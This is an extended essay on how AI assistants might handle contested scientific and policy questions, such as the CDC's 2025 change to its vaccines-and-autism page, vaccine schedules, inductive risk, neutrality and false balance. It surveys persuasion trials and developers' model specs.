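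Most real experts are somewhere in between. A colleague who reads the first expert's work might agree with it 95% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. Her agreement multiplies the odds by 1.9, which brings them to 7.6 to 1, or a probability of about 88%.

A language model's training text may include thousands of articles that all draw on one report. The number of articles shows how often people repeated the finding, not how many people checked it. A capable model can do some checking that Goldman's novice cannot, such as reading a study's supplementary tables. But then the user is the novice, and the assistant is one more expert whose reasoning she can't easily check.

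### The CDC's page on autism

Until 19 November 2025, the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that vaccines do not cause autism. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CDC replaces website on vaccines and autism with false and misleading statements*, the page used to begin by reporting that studies showed no link. The new version begins by calling that conclusion "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that researchers have not ruled out a link between autism and the vaccines babies receive.

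The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed, with an asterisk and a note that it remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the doctor who chairs the Senate's health committee and whose vote helped make Robert F. Kennedy Jr. health secretary. CDC officials said that political appointees in the health department had made the change without the agency's specialists (CBS News, *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*). Kennedy later told *The New York Times* that he had ordered the change himself.

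The department's spokesman, Andrew Nixon, called the change a "common-sense update" and said that studies had not definitively ruled out a link. The department defends the change more fully on the page itself, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*. It cites the Data Quality Act, which requires the information federal agencies publish to be objective and sound. It concedes that official reviews found strong evidence against a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, but objects that all of this evidence is observational.

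Its better argument concerns other vaccines babies receive in their first year. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Federal reviews in 2014 and 2021 reached the same conclusion.

Researchers have studied MMR far more closely than those vaccines, and an assistant should admit it. But a lack of studies is not evidence of harm, and the study of 1.2 million Danish children found no more neurodevelopmental disorders among those who received more aluminium from such vaccines. The department mentions that study but emphasises one supplementary result, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. The study looked at 50 disorders, so one such result could easily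 have arisen by chance.

Scientists replied that no study could provide what the department was demanding. David Mandell, who directs an autism research centre in Philadelphia, pointed out that science cannot prove a negative, according to KFF Health News' *What To Know About the CDC's Baseless New Guidance on Autism*. Nixon did not respond when reporters asked the department for a specific study showing a link. The AAP's president, Susan Kressly, cited more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people, by independent researchers in seven countries. The American Medical Association also rejected the change (The Hill, 2025), as did national autism and disability groups in AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC's Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025).

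### Whom should a novice believe?

Someone who knew nothing about vaccines could still use Goldman's criteria here. Many organisations objected, but most of them rely on the same studies, so their judgments are not independent. The studies themselves are much stronger evidence, because researchers using different records in seven countries are unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

Kennedy's track record on this question is poor. He promised to finish his research into the causes of autism by September 2025. Almost a year after that deadline, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that the research had produced no evidence against vaccines. The evidence on conflicts of interest is more mixed. Kennedy founded an anti-vaccine group, but Paul Offit, one of the sharpest critics of the CDC's new messaging on vaccines and autism, co-invented a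 rotavirus vaccine (CIDRAP News, *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*).

Credentials are the criterion most likely to mislead an assistant. A developer might reasonably tell a model to trust the CDC on health, because the agency's scientists had earned that trust over decades. But in November 2025 the CDC changed its web page on vaccines and autism without involving those scientists in the decision. An assistant therefore needs to know who within an institution assessed the evidence, and should be suspicious when an official conclusion reverses without new data.

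The text has changed little since. In July 2026 the department replaced the note about Cassidy with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Cassidy called this a "sign of good faith" and cleared the way for Erica Schwartz, the president's nominee to lead the agency, according to CIDRAP News' *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee*. Schwartz had told senators that she accepted the overwhelming evidence on vaccines and autism, Scientific American reported. The page still cited a 2010 study linking hepatitis B vaccine to autism, which its publisher had retracted in May for "fundamental methodological flaws", according to NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. In September the page still included both the disputed claim and the retracted study.

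Researchers do not appear to have published a test of how chatbots answered questions about autism after the change. A model relying on older text would probably repeat the old wording, while one that searched the web might find the new page and treat it as authoritative. Researchers could run a simple experiment by putting the old page, the new page or neither in the prompt and asking each model the same question.

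### Vaccine schedules that differ for good reasons

Countries also disagree about which vaccines to give and when. Hepatitis B, a virus that attacks the liver, becomes a lifelong infection in about 90% of babies who catch it around birth. The World Health Organization recommends vaccinating every newborn, and the United States has done so since 1991. Denmark tests pregnant women and vaccinates only the newborns of those who carry the virus. Britain does the same at birth but vaccinates all other babies from eight weeks.

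The Danish policy makes sense where the virus is rare and clinics find nearly every infected mother. It would be riskier in the United States, where more pregnant women miss the test. ABC News' *Changes to hepatitis B vaccine recommendations could leave millions of children vulnerable* describes a computer model that followed 3.6 million simulated American babies to age 20 and compared three policies for babies whose mothers test negative.

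| Policy | Chronic infections, compared with a dose at birth | Still vulnerable at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dose at birth for everyone | – | about 232,000 |
| First dose delayed to two months | 19% more | about 474,000 |
| Parents and doctors decide case by case | 83% more | about 1.8 million |

The third policy does worst, presumably because many families would never start. The percentages could still describe a small number of children, since few babies whose mothers test negative ever catch the virus. American advisers could accept every fact in the table and still choose to wait two months, as Britain does. They would be accepting more infections to spare newborns an injection.

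Such a difference can close, as it did over chickenpox vaccination. American doctors have vaccinated children against chickenpox since the mid-1990s, but Britain began only in January 2026. British advisers had feared that adults who no longer met infected children would lose a natural boost to their immunity and get more shingles, a painful illness caused by the same virus. The vaccine would then have helped children but harmed older people. Evidence from countries that already vaccinated eased this fear, and the advisers changed their recommendation.

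### Which American schedule?

In late 2025 the CDC's vaccine advisers, whom Kennedy had appointed after removing all 17 of their predecessors, voted to leave the decision on the newborn hepatitis B dose to parents and doctors. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children. Medical groups led by the AAP were already suing the government, and on 16 March a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked both changes. According to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026), the judge found that Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" people for a panel of experts.

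President Donald Trump tried again on 10 August with an executive order, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026). It recommends vaccinating all children against 11 diseases, including chickenpox but not hepatitis B. The previous number was 18, according to *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026).

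The White House argued that the United States recommends more childhood vaccines than any comparable country, and that most of those countries achieve high vaccination rates without mandates. That comparison supports only part of its executive order on childhood vaccines. Denmark manages without routine hepatitis B vaccination, but the order also recommends splitting MMR into three injections once such products are available and giving every vaccine at a separate visit where possible. Denmark and Britain do neither. The American Association of Immunologists made a similar complaint in *Executive Order on Childhood Vaccines Risks Increasing Preventable Illness and Deaths* (2026).

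The order does not change the official schedule. Only the CDC's director can do that, after an open meeting of the advisers (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2026). The March ruling had restored the schedule that applied before June 2025, and the government appealed only against the removal of the advisers. Its lawyers complained in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". When the appeals court heard the case on 6 October, the advisory panel had not met since the ruling.

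An American parent who asked an assistant for "the schedule" that month could therefore have meant the CDC's restored list, the president's shorter one, or the AAP's, which covers 18 diseases, according to YubaNet. The assistant should tell her whose list each one is and find out which vaccines her state requires for school.

### When two authorities can both be right

Denmark and the United States can give different advice on hepatitis B vaccination at birth and both be right, because the benefit depends on how common the virus is and how reliably clinics test mothers. But if they disagree about whether vaccines cause autism, at least one of them is wrong, unless children's bodies respond differently in the two countries.

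This suggests that when two authorities give different advice, an assistant should look for a local fact or an openly stated value that explains the difference. If it finds one, it should give the user her own country's advice and the reason it differs. Otherwise, at least one authority is probably mistaken, and the assistant should follow the evidence regardless of where the user lives.

The health department argues that Danish studies may not apply to American children, who receive vaccines on a different schedule. It is fair to ask whether the risk differs between countries, but a 2015 study of 95,727 American children by Jain and colleagues also found no link between MMR and autism.

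Some disagreements fit the rule less well. No local fact explains why agencies differ on glyphosate, and qualified people disagree about it, so an assistant should report the disagreement. The same recommendation can also be well founded in one country and poorly founded in another. Danish officials can justify their policy with Danish infection rates, but American advisers who copied it without looking at American rates would lack that justification. Murphy's ruling cannot settle whether newborns need the vaccine, because he ruled on how the government had made its decisions.

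The rule also requires the assistant to judge evidence for itself, and many people would rather a private company's product didn't do that. An assistant that followed each country's official body would avoid this problem, but in November 2025 it would have started telling American parents that the link with autism was an open question.

### How much proof is enough?

The department demands that studies "rule out" a link, but evidence is never complete, so scientists have to decide when they have enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*.

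Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that a product is harmful. If a regulator calls it safe, the expected loss is p × M, where M is the loss from missing a real danger. If she calls it unsafe, the expected loss is (1 − p) × F, where F is the loss from a false alarm. She should call it unsafe when p × M is the larger of the two, which happens when p is above F/(F + M).

| Product | Cost of a false alarm (F) | Cost of a missed danger (M) | Call it unsafe if p is above |
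|---|---|---|---|
| A hair dye with many substitutes | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| A medicine with few substitutes | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| The only vaccine in an epidemic | 8 | 2 | 80% |

Suppose the evidence gives the dye, the medicine and the vaccine each a 20% chance of being harmful. The regulator should call only the dye unsafe. Two countries could likewise agree on the evidence but disagree about whether to call a product unsafe.

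The health department could have defended its new text on these grounds, but it would have had to argue that wrongly reassuring parents is much worse than wrongly frightening them, and to count the children who catch measles or whooping cough because their parents waited. Instead, it presented the change as a correction of fact. The formula's threshold falls to zero only if a false alarm does no harm, and a department that withholds reassurance until studies have excluded every possibility is acting as if that were true.

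The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report the probability and let others decide what to do. An assistant could follow this advice by telling the user that the chance of harm is 20% and leaving out the word "unsafe".

Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that the problem begins before anyone calculates a probability, because scientists' choices have already shaped the data. One of her examples is a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Three groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver over 12 years and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth cancerous will make dioxin look more dangerous than one who calls none of them cancerous.

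Douglas's argument makes facts and values harder to separate, but it does not make every estimate a matter of taste. The pathologists' choices could affect how dangerous dioxin seemed, but no plausible choice about doubtful cases would turn the Danish autism study into evidence that MMR poses a large danger. Where such choices do matter, an assistant can repeat the calculation under different assumptions, as in the comparison of nuclear power and coal, and tell the user whether the answer changes.

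### What the farmers knew

In May 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. Officials first told sheep farmers not to worry, then in June banned them from moving or slaughtering their animals. They expected the ban to last about three weeks because they believed the soil would soon lock the caesium away, as clay does. But in the hills' acid, peaty soil, caesium remains available to the grass, so the sheep kept eating it. The last British restrictions ended in 2012.

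The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and described in *Misunderstood Misunderstandings* (1992) what else the scientists had missed. Advisers suggested keeping sheep in the cleaner valleys, which farmers knew had too little grass. Scientists tested whether a mineral called bentonite would absorb the caesium by spreading it on plots and fencing sheep in. Farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would do badly in pens. The scientists ignored them, but later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason the farmers had given.

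In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans regard the farmers as experts on hill sheep who lacked certificates, though readers often take the case as an argument for trusting the public over experts. On Collins and Evans's reading, the officials went wrong by consulting too few kinds of expert, and the opinion of a random sample of Londoners would not have helped.

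An assistant trained mostly on published text is likely to repeat the officials' mistake, because hill farmers seldom write down what they know. If a farmer reports that water collects in a field the official map shows as dry, the assistant should treat her report as evidence about the field. But radiation specialists still know more than she does about how caesium affects people who eat lamb.

### Mistaken fears and fears that express values

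The Cumbrian farmers were right about the facts, but Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, worries about cases in which the public is wrong. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argues that people who picture a disaster vividly tend to ignore how unlikely it is, and that governments under pressure then pass laws that waste money or create worse dangers. He wants expert agencies, guided by cost-benefit analysis, to protect regulation from such mistakes.

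Mistaken fear can kill. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year.

Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and two colleagues reviewed Sunstein's book in *Fear of Democracy* (2006). Research on cultural cognition had found that people's views of a risk vary with their values, so they replied that many public fears are not simple miscalculations. A person who fears nuclear power may be objecting to a society run by large companies and distant officials. If agencies dismiss this as an error, the decision will reflect the experts' values but not hers. Experts have outlooks too, and surveys of toxicologists had found that those who worked for industry considered chemicals less dangerous than those at universities did.

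Sunstein answered in *Misfearing* (2006) that values often affect beliefs because people who know little about a hazard believe those around them, who tend to share their values. The resulting belief can be false even if the values behind it are respectable. He thinks a democratic government should respond to its citizens' values, but not to their factual mistakes.

Each side is right about some users. Kahan and his colleagues show why an assistant that recites death rates may not address a user's actual concern, but if governments treated every widespread fear as a value, a majority could use safety law to suppress whatever it disliked. Sunstein's position depends on being able to tell values from mistakes, which is hard for a regulator with millions of citizens and easier for an assistant talking to one person. If a user calls a planned reactor dangerous, the assistant can ask whether she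 would also object if the same company imposed a wind farm on her village in the same way. If she would, her objection is not about the reactor's safety record.

Even when experts have the facts right, they need not be the ones to decide how much risk is acceptable. American obstetricians used to offer amniocentesis, a test for conditions such as Down's syndrome, mainly to women aged 35 or over. One reason was that at that age the chance of finding such a condition roughly equalled the chance that the test would cause a miscarriage. The doctors knew both probabilities better than their patients did. But setting the cut-off there meant treating the two outcomes as equally bad, and many women would much rather risk one than the other. In 2007 the obstetricians' professional college recommended making the test available to women of any age.

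## Can it stay neutral?

If an assistant gives a pregnant woman both probabilities and lets her decide whether to have amniocentesis, it is neutral about values but not about facts. People who want a "neutral" assistant may mean this, or they may want it to refuse to answer, give both sides equal space, or report each position in proportion to its support.

### Four kinds of neutrality

The table shows how each kind of neutral assistant might answer two questions.

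| Kind of neutrality | "Is GM food safe?" | "Should my country build reactors?" |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer | "I don't take positions on this." | "That is a political question." |
| Equal space | A paragraph calling GM food safe and one of the same length calling it harmful | A paragraph for building and one of the same length against |
| In proportion to support | Mostly the assessment bodies' conclusion, with a sentence on the scientists who dispute it | Depends on whose support counts |
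| Facts stated, values open | "Approved GM foods are as safe to eat as conventional ones. You may still object to seed patents." | Figures on deaths, cost and waste, then a question about which matter most to the user |

An assistant that refuses to discuss GM food withholds something researchers know. No evidence can settle the question about reactors, but an assistant that refuses to discuss them still deprives the user of the figures she needs to make up her own mind.

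Equal space suits the question of new reactors better, because informed people support and oppose them for good reasons. Giving equal space to the claim that approved GM foods make people ill would be a false balance. Even on reactors, two sides may be too few, because many of the opponents in Radiant Energy Group's survey wanted existing plants to keep running. A paragraph for and a paragraph against would leave out their view.

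An assistant that reports views in proportion to their support must decide whose support counts. In Pew's 2014 surveys, scientists were far more likely than the American public to call GM foods safe. Counting scientists' support makes sense here because they are trained to judge the evidence. But most of the scientists surveyed also wanted more nuclear reactors. If an assistant gave most of its answer to the case for building them, it would be treating the scientists' views on cost and waste as scientific findings.

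The assistant can answer both questions by stating facts and leaving value judgments open, although it has to decide which claims are factual. Where qualified people dispute the facts, as with glyphosate, it also has to report their positions in proportion to the evidence.

### Reasons to hold back

A voter who has to live near a new reactor may care about things the assistant never asked about. If it tells her how to vote, she may adopt its weighting of the risks without noticing that the advice depends on one.

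An assistant that corrects people may also leave them dependent on it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with a chatbot weakened false beliefs but built no lasting skill in telling true claims from false ones. This is a good reason for an assistant to explain how researchers reached a conclusion, but not to refuse to answer, since a refusal doesn't teach the skill either.

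An adviser that takes sides can also lose the trust of half its audience. In 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19* (2023) describes an experiment in which Floyd Zhang showed the endorsement to some Americans. Trump supporters who saw it trusted the journal less and asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines, and there was little sign that it changed anyone's view of the candidates. An assistant that campaigned for nuclear reactors might likewise lose users who would otherwise have believed its advice about measles.

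A single model can also reach many people. Suppose 20 million people in ten countries ask the same assistant about nuclear power, and its answer changes the minds of 2% of them. The developer would have moved 400,000 people in one direction without consulting any electorate. Since models' default stances are so similar, a second assistant would often shift opinion in the same direction. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models can also persuade people of falsehoods.

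### Why neutrality is never complete

The Leipzig Declaration of 1995 purported to refute the scientific consensus on climate change. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* notes that many of the declaration's 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and that 12 denied signing it. An assistant that presents "both sides" has to decide whether to treat the signatories as one of them. Including them makes the science look less settled, but leaving them out requires the assistant to judge who counts as an expert.

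Declining to answer also has effects. Most Greeks expect GM food to do harm, and a user in Athens who asks whether it is safe and gets no answer will probably keep the view she already had. A parent who gets no answer about the MMR vaccine still has to decide what to do, and the easiest choice is to postpone the injection.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that AI cannot be neutral, which it defines as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Moderation is also a political position, neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, and doing nothing tends to help whichever side is stronger. Nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, because that would require either predicting all the consequences of its answers or knowing its developers' intentions. Training data and human ratings also carry biases, and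 a model that is balanced on average can still give one user a slanted answer.

These arguments show that perfect neutrality cannot be achieved, but some answers are more neutral than others. Fisher and colleagues take this point from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, at three levels: a single answer, a whole system, and all the systems people use.

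| Level | Technique | Applied to a question about reactors | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | Decline to discuss it | Withholds useful information |
| Answer | Avoidance | Say how many reactors the country has | Can confuse users or seem to endorse the status quo |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Present every reasonable view | Long, and can make weak views look strong |
| Answer | Output transparency | Take a side and label the answer as biased | A labelled bias can still influence people |
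| System | Uniform neutrality | Give everyone the same answer | Ignores differences between users |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Share each user's own leaning | Reinforces what the user already thinks |
| System | System transparency | Publish the model's known leanings | Does not remove them |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Let people choose among models with different leanings | Contradictory answers, and room for misinformation |

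Two of these techniques conflict. Under uniform neutrality, an assistant would give users in France and Germany the same answer about nuclear reactors, while under reflective neutrality it could agree with both a supporter in Lyon and an opponent in Leipzig. A developer could therefore call its model neutral whether or not the model adapted to local opinion.

Labels may also do less than their supporters hope. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or more detailed warnings about AI's weaknesses. The detailed warnings reduced trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect. However, they did not make people more confident about when to rely on it, and trusting every answer a little less does not help users spot the bad ones.

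Fisher and colleagues also chose the technique they thought best for each type of question, then tested how existing models behave. They thought questions about universal human rights deserved a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 68.8% of them. GPT-4o came closest to the researchers' choices overall, but it had also labelled all the models' answers, including its own, and a human check of a small sample agreed with its labels only 75% of the time.

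The researchers acknowledge that fixed rules struggle with a question such as "Is climate change caused by human activity?", which is politically disputed but has a factual answer. "Is GM food safe?" is the same kind of question, and an assistant that sorted questions by how controversial they were would mishandle it.

### What equal space does to readers

Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke tested false balance about vaccines in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013). Participants who read a news article with claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that medical experts were divided.

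An assistant that presents both sides may make experts seem more divided than they are, even if it adds that nearly all scientists are on one side. In Derek Koehler's experiments in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), every participant saw how many experts on a panel took each position, and some also read one comment from each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts than those who saw only the counts.

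Repeating a false claim can make it more believable. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that a single repetition made climate-skeptical claims seem truer, even though at least 90% of the participants in each experiment accepted that people are changing the climate. An assistant that describes a myth, rebuts it and then mentions it again in a summary may partly undo its rebuttal.

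Perceived agreement affects what people believe. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, researchers told some participants that scientific agreement on either climate change or GM food was high, and told others that it was low. This changed how much agreement participants perceived, which shifted their own beliefs on both subjects.

### Telling people what scientists agree on

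*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of plainly stating the consensus. Its 10,527 participants initially underestimated the 97% agreement among climate scientists by an average of 12 percentage points. The error was largest in China (21 points) and smallest in Germany (8 points).

Reading the correct figure raised people's estimates by 0.47 standard deviations more than reading an unrelated message did, so the average person who read it gave a higher estimate than about 68% of those who did not. It had much smaller effects on belief that the climate is changing (0.06), belief that human activity is the main cause (0.10), and worry (0.05). There was weak evidence against any direct effect on support for public action.

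These results are close to what an assistant that leaves values open should aim for, though an advocate would find them disappointing. People learned what scientists think without being pushed towards a policy. Also telling them that 88% of climate scientists call climate change a crisis, which is partly a value judgment, did not increase worry or support for action.

The message corrected misperceptions more among people who distrusted climate scientists and people on the political right, probably because their estimates started lower. This partly reassures developers who fear that stating a consensus will alienate sceptics. But the participants were volunteers, 68% had a university degree, and each saw the message only once. The experiment was also about climate change, so a similar statement about GM food in Greece or vaccines in Hungary could have a different effect.

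### Chatbots that promote vaccines

Researchers have also tested chatbots that openly favor one side. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui province. The chatbot combined GPT-4 with a database drawn only from health authorities. For two weeks, parents of girls in half the classes could ask it about the HPV vaccine, which most families in China have to pay for.

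By the end, 7.1% of the 1,294 parents with access to the chatbot had booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughters, compared with 1.8% of the 1,377 without it. Most had only booked. Seventeen girls in the chatbot group had received the vaccine, and one in the other group had.

Willingness to vaccinate and confidence in the vaccine changed by about the same amount among parents who had the chatbot and parents who didn't. But 49.1% of parents with the chatbot consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of those without it. The chatbot also told parents where to get the vaccine and how to book, so it may have helped people who were already willing rather than changed anyone's values. Some of the effect could have come from the reminders the researchers sent every four days.

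The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine reports that the team is working to bring the chatbot to other countries, including Japan. The Japanese government stopped actively recommending the HPV vaccine in 2013, after reports of side effects, and resumed only in 2022. In those years, a chatbot that relied on each country's authorities would have encouraged parents to vaccinate their children in Britain but not in Japan, even though both countries had the same evidence.

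Trials elsewhere give less reason to think that chatbots are unusually persuasive about vaccines. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to one of two chatbots, an official leaflet or nothing. Compared with nothing, the leaflet raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations, and the chatbots by 0.48 and 0.33. After 45 days, the chatbots' effect had gone, but the leaflet still had a modest effect. Neither the chatbots nor the leaflet increased the number of children whose parents reported them as vaccinated.

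A larger American trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, had a similar result with 7,368 people. Talking to GPT-4 Turbo raised parents' intention to vaccinate by about 10 points out of 100 for sons and 8 for daughters. A government brochure raised it by 8 and 6 points, and the differences between the chatbot and the brochure were not statistically significant. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026) quotes Sharath Chandra Guntuku, senior author on the three-country trial, who says that comparing a chatbot to nothing "isn't really a fair test".

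*Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Hong Kong that gave 91 vaccine-hesitant adults a five-week course with a chatbot and sent 86 others links to government websites. Hesitancy about COVID-19 vaccines did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who took the course reported more readiness to be vaccinated and more trust in the government, each by about half a standard deviation. One of the course's five modules covered the government's own efforts. The study was small, and the researchers removed many outlying results, so the finding is tentative. Still, a developer that promotes a vaccine through an official programme may also end up promoting the officials.

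### Facts can persuade without trying to

All four trials used chatbots designed to encourage vaccination. None included a chatbot told to present both sides, so they can't show whether a neutral one would have done worse.

The closest evidence comes from *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). In the study, Americans named a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with GPT-4, whose instructions varied between participants.

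| Instruction to the model | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Persuade, using evidence | 10.9 points |
| Inform rather than persuade | 11.6 points |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

Telling the model not to persuade made no detectable difference, though the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about six points. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds also made little difference, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points.

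The American philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he thought neutrality of effect was impossible. The model told to inform came closer to neutrality of aim than the model told to persuade, but had about the same effect. It still supplied counterarguments, so it was not neutral between the two sides. An assistant that accurately answers a question about GM food will also change minds wherever many people are mistaken, so a developer that wants to avoid influencing anyone would have to withhold the facts.

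### Precaution in Germany and Greece

Many authorities tell people that there is no evidence of harm but also advise them on how to be careful. Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, tested how 2,169 adults in Germany and Greece react to this combination. Everyone read that research had found no harm from mobile phone radiation below the legal limits, although some uncertainty remained. A second group also read how to reduce their exposure, for example by using a headset. A third group got the same advice and an explanation that precaution means acting before a risk is proven.

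The simple advice did not significantly increase worry or reduce trust in the authorities. Compared with people who read only the basic facts, those who also read the advice felt more able to protect themselves and found the text more consistent, but they rated phones as more dangerous if used without precautions. Earlier studies had often found that precautionary messages raised concern, perhaps because many described official limits instead of steps people could take themselves.

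The researchers had hoped that the explanation of precaution would reassure people, but it raised average worry to 3.61 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.31 for the basic text (an effect of 0.19 standard deviations). Trust did not change. Worry may have risen partly because the text was longer, since people might assume that a subject needing so much explanation must be serious.

The difference between the countries was about six times as large. Average worry was 4.30 in Greece and 2.55 in Germany, a gap of 1.19 standard deviations. An assistant that chose its words perfectly could still leave most of that gap in place. At least for users worried about phones, a short practical step seems more useful than a lecture on scientific uncertainty.

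### When both sides deserve space

An assistant that always gave a false position equal space would mislead users even when it had the right answer, though doing so might seem a sensible precaution against its own mistakes. Finnegan (2025), in *Vaccine information*, reports a test of older models in which 10% to 15% of answers to health questions were inaccurate. When asked in the same test whether vaccines are linked to autism, GPT-4 did better than giving both sides, replying that there was "no credible scientific evidence" for a link.

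An assistant can still mention people who disagree and take their objections seriously without giving their views equal space. If a user has read the 2015 statement denying a consensus on GM food, the assistant can tell her which of its objections are sound and which are not.

The experiments on false balance give no reason to avoid equal space in the debate over building reactors, because people mainly disagree about what matters most. The assistant could reasonably give a voter the best case for building new reactors, for only keeping the old ones running, and for closing them all. Each case should still use accurate facts. The case against nuclear power can include the objection that it leaves waste for future generations, but the assistant should not accept the false claim that a reactor could explode like an atomic bomb as part of that case.

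## What have developers and governments told assistants to do?

Several developers have published rules on how their models should handle disputed questions. People usually call such a document a *model spec*, though Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish model specs, with little independent guidance on how to write them. Models do not always behave as their developer's spec describes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the latest version of its Model Spec.

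### OpenAI on objectivity

In its first Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI told the assistant to take an objective point of view and not to try to change anyone's mind. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists both among the spec's defaults in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the Earth is flat. In the preferred reply, the assistant mentioned that the Earth is closer to a sphere, then added that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. Under the same rule, the assistant would correct a parent who thought the MMR vaccine causes autism in one sentence, then politely drop the subject.

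OpenAI changed its approach in 2025. Its new Model Spec stated that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI told the assistant to describe significant views fairly, especially those backed by reliable sources. On moral questions, the assistant was to give context, such as laws and cultural perspectives, without taking a stance, except to condemn violations of fundamental human rights. This is close to stating facts and leaving values open. But a question like "Is it safe to live near a nuclear plant?" is both factual and moral, and the assistant has to separate the two itself.

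OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks its rules, and the ranking determines whether local opinion can change the assistant's answer. Nobody can override a root-level rule, and only OpenAI can change a system-level one. Developers' instructions come next, then users'. Only an explicit request can override a user-level default, but a hint, such as something in the user's history, can override a guideline, which is the lowest level. In ChatGPT, "customization, personalization, and localization" may never override anything above a guideline, except to comply with the law.

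Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the version of 29 October 2026 with its predecessor and found the group of principles containing this rule unchanged. Objectivity also remains a strong default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. Under OpenAI's definitions, a default that only an explicit request can override ranks above a guideline.

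ChatGPT therefore should not tell a user in Athens that GM food is dangerous just because most Greeks think so. Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI réorganise son Model Spec* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on language and culture. The tone of the answer may therefore differ between Athens and Boston, but the risk estimate should be the same.

The exception for legal compliance could be large. If a country made it illegal to contradict the health ministry about a vaccine, OpenAI could adapt ChatGPT there without breaking its own rule, though it has committed to telling people when it adapts a model significantly because of local laws. The localization rule binds only OpenAI's own products. OpenAI encourages but does not require other companies that build on its models to follow it, and an organic food company could explicitly instruct a GPT model to argue against GM crops.

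### The new default on social norms

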